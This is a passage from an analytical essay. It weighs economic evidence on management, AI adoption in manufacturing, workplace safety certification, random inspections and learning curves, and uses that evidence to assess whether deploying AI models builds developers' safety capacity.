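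A simple comparison of the same data can be badly misleading. When Bloom and colleagues compared plants with themselves over time, each percentage-point increase in the adoption of good practices was associated with about 0.6 percent fewer defects, which could have been chance. When they used the randomly assigned consulting as an instrument, the reduction was about 2 percent. The estimates likely differ because plants adopted better practices when their quality was getting worse, and the consultants reported that such plants were often the keenest to adopt them. Similarly, if an AI developer tightens its safety practices after a bad launch, those practices could look useless.

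### American owners and the returns to computers

Well-managed firms may also adopt technology sooner because they get more out of it. In *Americans Do IT Better*, Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2012) studied workplaces in Britain between 1995 and 2003. In industries that rely heavily on information technology (IT), such as retail and wholesale, having 10 percent more IT per worker was associated with about 0.5 percent higher productivity at workplaces owned by American multinationals. At other workplaces, including those owned by other multinationals, the figure was only about 0.1 percent.

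American-owned workplaces also had much more IT per worker, as one would expect if IT and American management are complements. A second dataset, on firms in seven European countries, included a survey of how they hired, promoted, rewarded and dismissed people. American firms were more aggressive about rewarding good performers and removing poor ones, and this accounted for most of their higher returns to IT. The researchers assume only that American management is different and complements IT, not that it is better in general.

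A comparison of British workplaces before and after takeovers suggests that American companies didn't simply buy the ones that were already best at using computers. Before the takeover, workplaces bought by American companies got no more from their IT than those bought by others. Afterward, they got significantly more.

The test makes it unlikely that American buyers were picking workplaces with unusually productive IT. Comparing American takeovers with other takeovers also helps separate the effect of an American owner from the disruption of any change of owner. But the buyers may have chosen workplaces with unused potential that didn't show up in the earlier figures. A new owner can also change software, suppliers and senior staff at once. The takeovers therefore suggest that American owners brought something that made IT more productive, but don't prove that it was how they managed people.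 The results also show what firms gained from technology rather than how soon they adopted it.

### General management is not safety capacity

Given these studies, better-run AI developers may well release models sooner too. But the British firms were deciding whether to use a product that someone else had built and tested, while a developer decides whether to release its own product, which could harm other people. The developer's decision is more like a firm's move from a trial to regular use, and Coyle and colleagues found no sign that better-managed firms were more likely to make that move.

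A bigger problem with applying the results to safety is that a management score measures how systematically an organization pursues its goals, whatever they are. A developer that set a launch date for every model, tracked progress each week and paid bonuses for meeting the schedule would score well on tracking and targets, the two practices most closely linked to AI use. It could do so without anyone looking for misuse or having the authority to stop a launch.

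Better management reduced defects in the Indian plants partly because the owners paid for the resulting repairs and wasted cloth. When an AI model helps someone commit fraud, the victim bears most of the cost. Good management makes a developer able to prevent such harm without giving it a reason to.

General management skills could still be a necessary part of safety capacity. Before the consultants arrived, 13 of the 14 treated plants recorded their defects, but only four reviewed the records daily, and none had a standard way to analyze them and act on the results. A developer could similarly record how people misuse its models without having a routine for analyzing those records and acting on them. To find out whether safer developers release first, researchers would have to score these routines directly before the release, by checking who reads the misuse reports, how soon they act on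 them, and whether they can delay a launch.

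## What adopting a technology does to a firm's practices

In the British survey and the Indian experiment, good management came first and technology followed. But a new technology can also change how a firm tracks its work and deals with problems. If using AI generally improved such routines, OpenAI's claim that deployment builds safety capacity would gain some support from outside the AI industry. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied American factories in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* and concluded that AI use had weakened management at older plants.

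### AI use and management in 28,500 plants

The researchers helped the US Census Bureau write questions about AI for its 2021 survey of management in manufacturing. Their sample covers about 28,500 plants, which on average have 170 employees and are 29 years old. The respondents, usually plant managers, reported whether the plant used AI in six kinds of work, including quality control, equipment maintenance and sales forecasting, and whether it used specific technologies such as machine vision. The researchers combined the answers into an index of AI use. They estimate that 23 percent of American plants used any AI.

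The same form measured structured management practices. Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2019) used earlier rounds of the survey in *What Drives Differences in Management Practices?* and found that these practices accounted for more than 20 percent of the variation in productivity among plants. They also found that 40 percent of the variation in management was between plants of the same firm, which is a good reason to study plants individually.

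Simply comparing AI users with other plants would mix the effect of AI with selection, so McElheran and colleagues used an instrument, which was whether a plant's manager said that a lack of AI expertise there had prevented or delayed the use of AI. About 12 percent of managers said so, and their plants scored 0.083 standard deviations lower on the AI index than otherwise similar plants.

The instrument works only if knowing about AI is otherwise unrelated to running a factory well. The researchers argue that this was true in 2021 because most plant managers had been in their jobs for more than five years, and hardly anyone hired a plant manager for AI skills in 2016. They also controlled for management practices and the share of employees with a degree, in case plants with AI expertise had better staff in general.

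### Older plants lost routines and younger ones may have gained them

McElheran and colleagues' estimates imply that one standard deviation more AI use lowered structured management by about 0.71 standard deviations at plants at least 25 years old. They report the fall as 0.83, but that figure is the difference between the effects at older and younger plants, and the estimated effect at younger plants was slightly positive. The table adds this difference to the younger-plant effect for the overall score, for the tracking and target practices, and for the two individual practices that the researchers emphasize.

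| Effect of one standard deviation more AI use on | Younger plants | Older plants minus younger | Older plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured management | +0.12 | −0.83 | −0.71 |
| Tracking and targets | +0.18 | −0.86 | −0.68 |
| Reviews of performance figures by non-managers | +0.17 | −0.29 | −0.11 |
| Awareness of production targets among staff | +0.25 | −0.29 | −0.04 |

In the last two rows, which are comparable with each other but not necessarily with the first two, most of the gap comes from a rise at younger plants. Each rise is at least twice its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Older plants seem to have lost some staff reviews, but their employees' awareness of targets barely changed, so the decline in the overall score must come largely from other practices.

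The estimates are also imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the main difference between older and younger plants runs from about 0.05 to 1.6 standard deviations, so older plants may have lost a large part of their management system to AI, or almost none of it.

The researchers' explanation is that older factories depend on routines for collecting what production workers know. Staff review the performance figures, notice that something is wrong and tell a manager. When an AI system takes over predicting breakdowns, the plant may stop holding these reviews and lose whatever else staff used to notice. Consistent with this, the researchers estimate that AI use reduces employment and wages mainly at older plants. Young plants have fewer such routines to disrupt and can build new ones around the system.

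### Three estimates of the productivity loss

McElheran and colleagues found that plants with more AI were more productive, but the advantage disappeared when they compared plants of similar size in the same industry. After they also controlled for management, other technology and capital, more AI was associated with lower productivity. Their three main estimates all show a loss, but one is far larger than the others.

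| Method | What it compares | Productivity loss for one standard deviation more AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Simple regression with controls | Similar plants in 2021 | 1.33% |
| Change within firms | About 55,000 firms in 2012 and 2017 | About 2% |
| Instrument | Plants in 2021 whose AI use depended on expertise | About 44% |

Productivity here means output after allowing for labor, capital and other inputs. The regression probably understates the loss, since the plants that expect to gain most from AI are the most likely to adopt it. The comparison within firms controls for lasting differences between firms, such as location. It assumes that almost no manufacturer used AI in 2012, and early adopters had up to five years to recover before the second measurement.

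Random errors in the survey answers pull both of these estimates toward zero. If some plants report AI they don't use and others overlook AI they have, plants with and without AI look more alike than they are. An instrument corrects for such errors. But errors alone could explain why the third estimate is so much larger than the first only if noise made up about 98 percent of the variation in measured AI use that remains after allowing for the controls. That much noise is hard to believe in a survey whose questions the Census Bureau had tested on respondents.

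The rest of the difference must come from something else. The instrumental-variable estimate covers only plants whose AI use depended on expertise, which may have suffered unusually large losses. The estimate may also reflect the effect of something other than AI. McElheran and colleagues favor the first explanation, and they warn against applying the 44 percent figure to firms that were well prepared for AI.

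Some other estimates made with the instrument are just as striking. An increase of one standard deviation in AI use reduced a plant's profit by about $11 million, which is as much as the average plant earned. It also reduced employment by about 43 percent and increased the number of industrial robots by about half. Stocks of half-finished goods grew, a sign that production had become less well coordinated. The directions of these effects fit a factory in the middle of a reorganization, but their sizes are a reason to examine the instrument closely.

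### The J-curve

Economists call an early loss followed by growth a J-curve, after its shape on a graph. Erik Brynjolfsson, who co-wrote the study, had earlier described the pattern in data on large public companies. A technology with many uses, such as electricity or computing, pays off only after firms have redesigned their work around it, and until then they bear the costs and get little in return. Some of the early loss can be an illusion, because accountants do not count new skills and procedures as output. The growth in inventories and the loss of jobs suggest that much of the disruption in these factories was real.

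For the later part of the curve, McElheran and colleagues followed manufacturers from 2017 to 2021. Firms with one standard deviation more AI use in 2017 had 0.8 percent more growth in employment, 0.5 percent more in revenue and 0.3 percent more in revenue per worker. These gains are much smaller than the productivity loss of about 2 percent between 2012 and 2017, although the measures of productivity differ between the two periods. The data do not show when, or whether, the average adopter's gains exceeded its losses.

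The recovery is also less certain than the loss. The researchers had no instrumental variable for the recovery and acknowledge that better firms may have been more likely both to adopt AI by 2017 and to grow afterward. They could follow only firms still in business in 2021, so survivorship bias may exaggerate the growth.

Recovery from an earlier slump is a less likely explanation, because a plant's growth over the previous two years did not predict its AI use in the 2021 survey. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an article on the same survey, reports that earlier productivity did not predict AI use either.

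Age also made a large difference. Between 2012 and 2017, the youngest firms became more productive as they used more AI, but the benefit shrank with firm age. By the study's coefficients, it reached zero at about age 13. Firms that aimed to grow by entering new markets or introducing new products also lost less than others. OpenAI and Anthropic are both younger than 13 and have expanded quickly, so the results for young, growing manufacturers probably fit them better, if these results apply to AI developers at all.

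### Could the instrument affect productivity by another route?

Plants whose managers did not name a lack of expertise had about 6 percent lower output per worker than plants whose managers did. The method counts this whole gap as an effect of their slightly greater use of AI. Because the difference in AI use was only 0.083 standard deviations, the estimated loss for a full standard deviation is about twelve times larger on the researchers' logarithmic scale, or 54 percent. The figure of 44 percent comes from the same calculation after allowing for capital. The method magnifies any other cause of the gap in the same way. If half of the gap had nothing to do with AI, the estimated loss would drop from 54 to 32 percent.

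The gap that the researchers attribute to AI could have another cause. The barriers that managers named most often were cost (43 percent) and the lack of a use for AI (28 percent). The shares for all the answers add up to almost exactly 100 percent, which suggests that each manager gave one main answer. If so, most of the plants that the instrument treats as having enough expertise either could not afford AI or saw no use for it. A manager who named a lack of expertise as the main obstacle had presumably found a use for AI and the money to pay for it. Such plants could well be more productive for reasons unrelated to AI, which would produce the same gap.

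McElheran and colleagues consider another objection, that a shortage of AI expertise might be a sign of general incompetence. They reply that plants reporting the shortage were more productive. That answers this objection but not the opposite one, that the shortage might be a sign of general competence.

Reverse causation is also possible. Managers answered both questions in 2021, and a plant that had already installed AI would probably have acquired the expertise by then, so its answer about barriers would partly result from adoption. The instrument would then reintroduce some of the selection it was meant to remove.

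Their most direct check uses two groups of plants in which the instrument, managers' answers about expertise, should not predict AI use. Job shops make small batches to order, so they have too little repetition for AI to learn from, and firms with a single plant are often too small to justify the expense. The answers did not predict AI use in either group. If they affect productivity only through AI, they should not predict productivity in these groups either. The estimated productivity gaps were small, at about 2 percent for job shops and 1 percent for single-plant firms. But both estimates have a margin of error of around 6 percentage points, so neither rules out a direct effect as large as the 6 percent gap in the full sample, and the check doesn't settle whether the instrument is valid.

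In another check, the researchers replaced their instrument with the answer that AI was already in wide use at the plant. The new instrument predicted AI use far more strongly, but the estimated effect on productivity was small and positive, and could have been due to chance. The researchers consider this consistent with managers being more likely to adopt AI when they expect more from it, and add that the costs may still have exceeded the expected gains. The large loss therefore depends on which answer to the same question they use as the instrument.

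The effect on management is also open to doubt because the same person typically reported both the barriers to AI and the plant's practices. Someone who filled in the form hastily might have mentioned fewer practices and given less thought to what was holding AI back, and the two answers would then be related even if AI had changed nothing.

### Management as both a control and an outcome

The productivity estimates compare plants with similar management scores, but according to the study, AI changes those scores. The estimates therefore exclude any part of the loss that comes from worse management.

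This control also undermines the claim that lost practices explain roughly half of the productivity loss at older plants. McElheran and colleagues reached that figure by multiplying the 0.83 fall in management by an estimate of management's effect on productivity from the experiment in Indian textile plants. This gave a loss of 32 percent, compared with a total loss of 68 percent. Using an estimate from American plants instead gave a loss of 29 percent.

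Percentages that compound can't be divided like this. A plant that loses 32 percent of its productivity and then 52 percent of the remainder has lost about 68 percent in all, so the first loss is well under half of the total. In an April 2025 draft, McElheran and colleagues had calculated the share using logarithms, which can be added, and reported one-third. But the 68 percent comes from a regression that already holds management constant, so any loss caused by worse management is additional to it. The calculation shows that losing these routines could reduce productivity substantially, but neither one-third nor one-half is a reliable estimate of their share of the total loss.

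### The plants behind the estimate

McElheran and colleagues calculate that only about 3 percent of the plants in their sample would have used AI heavily with the expertise but not without it. The large estimates apply to these plants. They were more likely than average to belong to a firm with several plants, but about half as likely to be at its headquarters and much less likely to have most of their information in digital form. One would expect AI to go badly in a factory that has few digital records and is far from the people who decided to invest in the technology.

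A frontier AI developer is almost the opposite of the plants whose adoption of AI depended on the instrument. Its records are digital, its leaders work near its engineers, and it would use AI whatever a survey found about its expertise. It resembles the plants that would have adopted AI anyway, and the instrument cannot be used to estimate the effect of adoption on those plants.

The survey also took place before ChatGPT, when the AI in these factories mostly inspected products, guided machines or made forecasts. Staff can start using a chatbot or a coding agent without rebuilding a production line, so the early loss may be smaller today. But these tools can take over reviewing and reporting in any office, and older plants seem to have dropped routines of this kind.

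### Both directions in one survey

The American survey also supports the idea that good management leads to AI use. Plants that scored one standard deviation higher on tracking and targets used 0.04 standard deviations more AI, after allowing for size, industry and other technology. Plants that tied pay and promotion closely to performance used slightly less. Coyle and colleagues also found that tracking and targets were the practices most closely related to AI use in Britain.

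At older plants, AI may weaken the same routines that make a plant likely to adopt it. A comparison made after adoption could then show no difference in management between AI users and other plants, because positive selection and a negative causal effect cancel out. At younger plants, both effects may be positive, in which case the comparison would overstate AI's benefit.

The two findings differ in strength. The link from management to AI is a correlation between answers given in the same year, and AI could have produced some of it by improving management at younger plants. The link from AI to management depends on the doubtful instrument. The British study scored management three years before asking about AI, so its timing is better for testing whether management leads to AI adoption, but it did not measure management afterward.

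### Italian firms and a cut in American aid

*The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers* (Giorcelli, 2019) relies on a budget cut in 1952, which is a more convincing instrument than a manager's opinion. The paper studies a U.S. program in Italy under the Marshall Plan, the American aid for rebuilding Europe after the Second World War. Small and medium-sized manufacturers in five regions could apply to send their managers to American firms for training, to buy advanced American machines with subsidized loans, or both. After officials had reviewed the applications, the United States unexpectedly cut the budget, so only firms in five provinces, one in each region, took part.

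This let Giorcelli compare firms that got help with firms that had asked for the same help but didn't get it. Location decided which firms got it, so keener or better-managed firms had no advantage. Giorcelli collected the accounts of all 6,065 eligible firms from five years before the program to 15 years after it. According to the online appendix, 804 firms applied for training, 1,178 for machines and 1,612 for both. Before the program, applicants in the five chosen provinces had been growing at about the same rate as applicants elsewhere, and the chosen provinces had suffered similar war damage to the others.

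The trained firms' productivity rose by 15 percent within a year and by 49 percent over 15 years, relative to firms that had wanted training but not received it, and was still rising at the end of that period. Of the trained firms, 90 percent survived for 15 years, compared with 68 percent of the others. More than 90 percent of the trained firms adopted the American practices, such as maintaining machines regularly and tracking orders, within three years and still used them 15 years later.

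In a 2016 draft of the study, Giorcelli estimated that new machines raised productivity by 8.7 percent after five years and 19.8 percent after ten, with no further increase. She also found that, unlike the trained firms, firms with only new machines showed no sign of hiring more educated managers, spending more on training or paying higher wages. These are rough measures of management, but they suggest that owning better technology did not by itself teach firms to run it better.

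Machines and training also worked better together. Firms that received both gained 12.1 percent more productivity over 15 years than the two separate effects combined, as Giorcelli reported on the economics site ProMarket. According to Microeconomic Insights' *How management practices drive firms' performance in the long run*, machines alone mainly helped firms that were already more productive, while training did most for larger firms that had been less productive. If deployment affects AI developers as machines affected Italian firms, it would help the capable ones most, and the weaker ones would still need training.

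The design has weaknesses, though smaller ones than the American study's. Only five provinces took part, so a local boom in one or two of them could have raised the results. Productivity is known only for firms that survived, which probably understates the benefit of training, because the weakest untrained firms closed and left the comparison. The evidence that machines and training complement each other is weaker than the rest. The budget cut decided who received help, but firms had chosen what kind of help to request, and those that wanted both machines and training may have been the best placed to combine them.

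Firms outside the program hardly copied the new practices. Giorcelli suggests that these firms may not have known about the practices or how to use them without American instructors. Also, 88 percent of the trained managers were still with the same firm 15 years later. AI developers publish some of what they learn, and some of their safety staff have left for competitors. Their lessons probably spread further than the program's did, which would help the industry but make it harder to see what any one developer gained from its own experience.

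### Lost productivity shows up sooner than lost safety

Neither study measured safety outcomes. Plants in the American survey reported whether they used AI to comply with environmental and safety rules, but McElheran and colleagues say nothing about injuries, spills or violations. Giorcelli found that trained firms improved their working and safety conditions, which is a change in practice, but gives no accident figures.

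Productivity is a poor measure of governance, partly because a firm can raise output by skipping checks and may produce less for a time after adding them. Governance mistakes can also take longer to notice. When a factory stops reviewing its performance figures, defects and delays can appear within weeks. If an AI developer stops reading misuse reports closely because a model now sorts them, serious harm may not follow for a long time, or may happen to people who never complain to the company.

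A developer comes closest to a factory adopting AI when it deploys its own models internally to write code, run tests and monitor other models. Staff who used to do this work by hand also noticed things nobody had asked them to look for. If developers go through a J-curve too, they could be least able to catch failures just after a new model takes over such work, which is also when they know least about how that model fails.

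## Safety certificates: selection and improvement measured together

Workplace safety standards are a closer comparison for AI governance than factory productivity, because the outcome being measured is safety. Employers in many countries have to report injuries, so researchers can study whether safer workplaces are more likely to adopt these standards and whether adopting them makes workplaces safer.

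Most of the research is on OHSAS 18001, a health and safety management standard that the British Standards Institution (BSI) published in 1999. ISO 45001 replaced OHSAS 18001 in 2018, according to OSHwiki, an encyclopedia from the European Union's workplace safety agency. To earn a certificate, an employer must set up routines, such as assessing risks and involving workers in safety decisions, and have an outside auditor check them.

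The certificate shows that an employer has a safety system, not that it has few injuries. Martin Cottam, who chairs the international committee for such standards, made this point in *ISO 45001* (2022), a podcast from the certification company LRQA. An employer with a poor injury record can qualify, so a finding that certified workplaces are safer would not just reflect the certification requirements.

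The same can't be said of the US government's Voluntary Protection Programs, which admit only employers with below-average injury rates. The economist David Levine (2012) explained the problem to Congress in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*. Suppose 100 average firms adopt the program's methods, and the methods do nothing. Two years later, some firms will have fewer injuries by luck. Because only those firms can join, the methods will seem to have made members safer.

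### American workplaces were safer before certification and improved after it

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, measured selection and improvement in the same data. According to Cottam, ten certification companies gave the researchers the name, address and certification date of every American site they had certified to OHSAS 18001, just over 1,300 sites. The researchers linked these sites to a government injury survey that goes to nearly 230,000 workplaces a year. According to BSI's *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation*, the study focused on roughly 300 certified sites. This is probably because the survey covers only a sample of workplaces.

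To measure selection, the researchers tested whether a site's injuries predicted its decision to certify within the next two years. In the early version of the study that Cottam discussed, each additional case of injury or illness lowered the odds of certifying by 21 percent, and each additional case that kept someone off work lowered them by 36 percent.

The researchers measured improvement by matching certified sites with similar uncertified ones and comparing changes in their injuries, a method called matched difference-in-differences. They estimate that certification reduced injury and illness cases by 20 percent and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24 percent.

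A simple comparison of certified and uncertified sites would have added the earlier difference to this reduction and exaggerated the benefit of certification. Even the 20 percent may include the effects of other changes. A site might seek a certificate because it has hired a new safety manager or a large customer has demanded fewer accidents, and either could have reduced injuries without certification.

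Matching can also mislead when one group is safer to begin with. An uncertified site with as few injuries as a certified one is more likely to have had a lucky year. When its injuries return to normal, the certified site will look better by comparison. The researchers reduced this risk by looking several years back, since luck rarely lasts that long.

### Danish workplaces did not improve further

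Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work*, followed 805 Danish workplaces that obtained a certificate and 12,297 matched workplaces that did not, between 2010 and 2018. Two years before certification, the certified group already had a 14 percent lower risk of severe accidents than the matched group. Three years after certification, the difference was practically the same, at 15 percent. The researchers found no reduction in reportable accidents overall either.

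If the errors in the two estimates for severe accidents are independent, the change between them could plausibly be anything from an 18 percent fall to an 18 percent rise. So a fall of 20 percent, like the American one, is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible.

Dyreborg and colleagues give two explanations for the early advantage. Safer workplaces may have chosen to certify, or workplaces may have become safer while preparing for the audit. In the second case, the safety system helped, but most of the benefit came before the study's first measurement. Accident records from before the preparations began could show which explanation is right.

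Certification may also add less in Denmark, because every company with 35 or more employees must already have a safety committee. The two studies differ less on severe accidents than on accidents in general, because the American estimate for the most severe cases was imprecise.

Another Danish analysis, *Forekomst af anmeldte arbejdsulykker og erhvervssygdomme på certificerede virksomheder* (2016), by the workplace safety authority Arbejdstilsynet, compared certified and uncertified workplaces between 2012 and 2014. After allowing for workplace size, it found that certified workplaces reported significantly more accidents in 7 of 14 industry groups. For accidents expected to keep someone off work for more than three weeks, the difference was significant in only 2 groups.

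Better reporting could explain much of this. Danish employers report only about half of the accidents they should, and a certified employer needs procedures for following the reporting rules. If certified workplaces reported every accident and others reported half, a certified workplace with 30 percent fewer accidents than an uncertified one would appear to have 40 percent more (0.7 ÷ 0.5 = 1.4). Employers are less likely to fail to report serious accidents, which fits the smaller gap for those.

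Changes in record-keeping can have a large effect on reported injury rates. Levine told Congress that reported injury rates at very large American factories more than doubled in the late 1980s, after the government fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor records. An AI developer that gets better at detecting misuse will likewise find more of it, and could look worse than a developer that hardly checks.

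### Spanish certificates cluster in dangerous industries

*OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) analyzed a government survey of 5,147 Spanish firms, 1,898 of them certified. Across 51 industries, those with more accidents per employee tended to have a larger share of certified firms. The correlation was about 0.62 for both minor and serious accidents, but there was no clear relationship for fatal accidents.

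Within industries, the picture was different:

| Industry | Firms certified | Minor accidents per 1,000 employees, certified firms | Minor accidents per 1,000 employees, other firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 45% | 105 | 186 |
| Metal | 42% | 102 | 120 |
| Chemicals | 37% | 42 | 77 |
| Mining and other manufacturing | 37% | 96 | 64 |
| Public administration and education | 29% | 18 | 18 |

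The differences between certified and other firms in the table were statistically significant only in construction and chemicals. Certified firms in both industries were also bigger, and bigger firms tend to have fewer minor accidents per employee, so the certificates may not have caused the differences.

The direction of selection thus depends partly on which firms are compared. Construction firms are more likely to certify than schools and have far more accidents, so certification is associated with more accidents across the whole economy, even though it is associated with fewer among construction firms. Viswanathan and colleagues compared similar sites, so their finding that safer sites certify is compatible with the Spanish pattern across industries.

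A comparison of AI developers could go wrong in the same way. The developers with the most capable models may have both the most safety staff and the most dangerous failures. Comparing them with makers of weak models would then make safety staff look harmful.

Firms' motives for certifying also matter. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues suggest that firms in dangerous industries certify to reassure critics, and that some adopt the paperwork without changing how they work. In Denmark, certified workplaces were exempt from visits by labor inspectors and received a "Smiley" on the safety authority's website (Madsen, Thorsen and colleagues, 2022, *Differences in occupational health and safety efforts between adopters and non-adopters*). These benefits might attract both safe employers who want public recognition and unsafe ones who want to avoid inspections.

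Madsen and colleagues surveyed Danish workplaces about their safety routines and about practical measures such as preventing accidents and reducing physical risks. By their own account, certified workplaces did better on both on average. But a small group of them did considerably worse than uncertified workplaces, and another had plenty of routines but few practical measures, so a certificate is a less reliable guide to a particular workplace than to the average one.

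Researchers also disagree about where certification helps most. Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, studied 211 listed American manufacturers and found that certification improved safety more where operations were complex and tightly linked. Lafuente and Abad, in *Analysis of the relationship between the adoption of the OHSAS 18001 and business performance*, found that accidents in Spain fell more in manufacturing than on construction sites or in offices. But Macpherson and colleagues found the reverse for a different safety certificate in Ontario. Certified firms' rate of injuries causing lost work time fell by 28 percent relative to similar firms, but there was no effect outside construction. Unmeasured selection could explain some of the improvement in construction.

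### Random inspections reduced injuries

Inspections are easier to study than certificates because a government can choose at random which workplaces to inspect. About half of American safety inspections instead follow an accident or a complaint. Injury rates at these workplaces are often high before the visit and may return to normal afterward whatever the inspectors do.

California's safety agency randomly selected firms in dangerous industries for inspection between 1996 and 2006. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 inspected firms with 409 others from the same industries and regions. They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims because inspectors often make firms keep fuller injury logs, which can make injuries seem to rise.

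Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4 percent and the cost of compensation claims by 26 percent. Evidence suggested the improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied. Claims averaged about $25,000 a year per firm, so the reduction saved roughly $6,600 a year in direct costs.

The researchers found no sign that inspections hurt business. By 2006, 4.4 percent of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6 percent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The estimated effects on employment, payroll and sales were all slightly positive, but the estimate for sales was too imprecise to rule out a fall of about 8 percent.

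The study was not quite a randomized trial, because the researchers did not have the list from which the agency had drawn firms and had to find similar firms for comparison. Some of these may have been firms that the agency had selected but its inspectors had decided not to visit. The US Department of Labor therefore rated the study's causal evidence as moderate, though it noted that injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

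The same researchers later studied a federal program that chose by lottery which of the most hazardous workplaces to inspect. Arnold Ventures, which funded the work, described the results in *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. Among 13,251 workplaces, selection for inspection reduced injuries that kept people off work by 3 percent over four years. If inspections had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise about 7 percent of the time, so the result is suggestive rather than strong.

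The effect of an actual inspection is probably larger. About a fifth of the selected workplaces were never inspected, and about a quarter of the others were inspected within the next three years, which made the two groups more alike. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimated that each inspection in the program reduced serious injuries by 9 percent over five years. They also calculated that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where it could expect to prevent the most.

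Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, reached a similar conclusion without the lottery, by using a cutoff above which inspections became much more likely. They estimated that an inspection prevented about 1.6 cases of lost or restricted work per 100 full-time workers. The inspection studies are better evidence of improvement than the certification studies because the inspected firms did not volunteer.

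Levine suggested that inspections help by making firms correct violations, giving them information or drawing their attention to safety. None of these requires a firm to take on more dangerous work. When an AI developer releases a model, journalists, outside researchers and regulators start to examine it. If the developer's practices then improve, that scrutiny, rather than anything the developer learned from users, may be the cause. A regulator could provide some of that scrutiny before a release.

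### Adopting a safety system is not deploying a product

A factory applying for a certificate already has dangerous machines, and certification adds ways to control them, usually without adding new danger. A developer that deploys a model does add a danger, and may not add any controls. A closer comparison would be a factory that installs a dangerous machine without changing its safety system, but none of these studies examines that.

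The studies are instead relevant to the governance that a developer adopts along with deployment, such as incident reviews, monitoring and outside audits. Suppose a developer starts monitoring for misuse when it launches a model, and then handles the next model better. The workplace evidence gives some reason to think the monitoring helped, but no reason to think the launch did. The developer could have started much of that monitoring while only its own staff were using the model.

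Even for these practices, the evidence is mostly about common injuries. The American certification study's estimate of the effect on the most severe cases was imprecise. In Spain, certified firms had more fatal accidents per employee, though deaths were so rare that a few firms could account for the difference. AI developers' safety frameworks are mainly meant to prevent rare catastrophes, and a system that reduces common injuries may do little to prevent them.

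## Learning by doing and how it is measured

Iterative deployment relies on learning by doing, whereas inspectors and auditors bring safety knowledge into a firm from outside. Learning by doing is improvement that comes from accumulated experience of an activity, not from the passage of time or outside research. Engineers and economists have measured it since the 1930s, mostly in factories, and much of what first looked like learning turned out to have other causes.

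### The learning curve

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labor, materials and overhead needed to build an aircraft fell as the total number built went up. Wright's estimates gave engineers a rule of thumb that each doubling of cumulative output cuts the inputs per plane by 20 percent, according to Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*. Later researchers found similar curves for machine tools, ships, semiconductors and nuclear power plants. The usual formula is:

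cost = a × (cumulative output)^−b

Here a is the cost of the first unit and b determines how fast the cost falls. Each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^−b, so a b of about 0.32 gives Wright's 20 percent drop. The cost falls quickly at first and then more slowly, because the first doubling takes only one more plane, while a company that has built 1,000 planes has to build another 1,000 for the next.

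In 1962, the economist Kenneth Arrow made learning by doing part of growth theory. He argued that people learn by trying to solve the problems that come up in production, so technical progress is partly a product of economic activity. He measured experience by cumulative investment instead of output, reasoning that users face new problems with every new machine.

A favorite early example was the Horndal ironworks in Sweden. Levitt, List and Syverson (2012) recount in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* that the plant made no new investment for 15 years, yet its output per hour of work rose by about 2 percent a year. The workers' growing experience may explain the gain, but the plant could also have picked up better methods from elsewhere in that time.

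### How outside progress can pass for learning

The economist William Nordhaus showed in 2014 how badly this can mislead. Suppose that a product's cost falls for two reasons, experience and outside progress. Experience lowers it according to the formula above, and outside progress lowers it at a rate of g a year however much the firm produces. After t years:

cost = a × (cumulative output)^−b × e^−gt

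If cumulative output grows at a steady rate of r a year, it is proportional to e^rt. The term for outside progress, e^−gt, is then proportional to (cumulative output)^−g/r, and the two terms merge:

cost = constant × (cumulative output)^−(b + g/r)

A researcher who plots cost against cumulative output will get a smooth learning curve, but its exponent will be b + g/r instead of b, where b is the true learning exponent, g is the yearly rate at which outside progress cuts the cost, and r is the yearly growth rate of cumulative output. With b = 0.1, g = 0.03 and r = 0.3, the measured exponent is 0.2. Each doubling of experience then seems to cut the cost by 13 percent, when its true effect is 7 percent. Cumulative output takes about 2.3 years to double at this growth rate, and in that time outside progress cuts the cost by another 7 percent, which the researcher wrongly attributes to experience.

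The error is larger for products that grow slowly, because more outside progress happens during each doubling. If r were 0.1 instead of 0.3, the same firm would seem to save 24 percent per doubling.

Reverse causation can produce a learning curve too, because lower prices bring in more customers. Suppose nobody learns (b = 0), prices follow costs down, and sales grow only because prices fall. If each 1 percent fall in price raises sales by 3 percent, then r is three times g, and the measured exponent is g/r, or one-third. Each doubling of output will seem to cut the cost by 21 percent, almost exactly Wright's figure, although the exponent depends only on how customers respond to prices.

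Both problems would affect a learning curve for AI safety. Published research makes everyone's models easier to control while developers gain experience, so a developer's models could get safer with each release even if the developer learned nothing from deploying them. Safer models may also attract more users, in which case safety would be causing deployment.

Controlling for time often fails when output grows steadily, because experience and time then increase together and their effects are almost impossible to distinguish in the data. Estimates become very imprecise and can change a lot with small changes to the method. To separate the two effects, researchers need a case in which output rose and fell for reasons that had little to do with cost.

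### Wartime factories

During the Second World War, American shipyards built thousands of cargo vessels known as Liberty ships, and the labor that went into each one fell sharply. In 1965 the economist Leonard Rapping attributed the fall to learning by workers and organizations, and the ships became a standard example of learning by doing.

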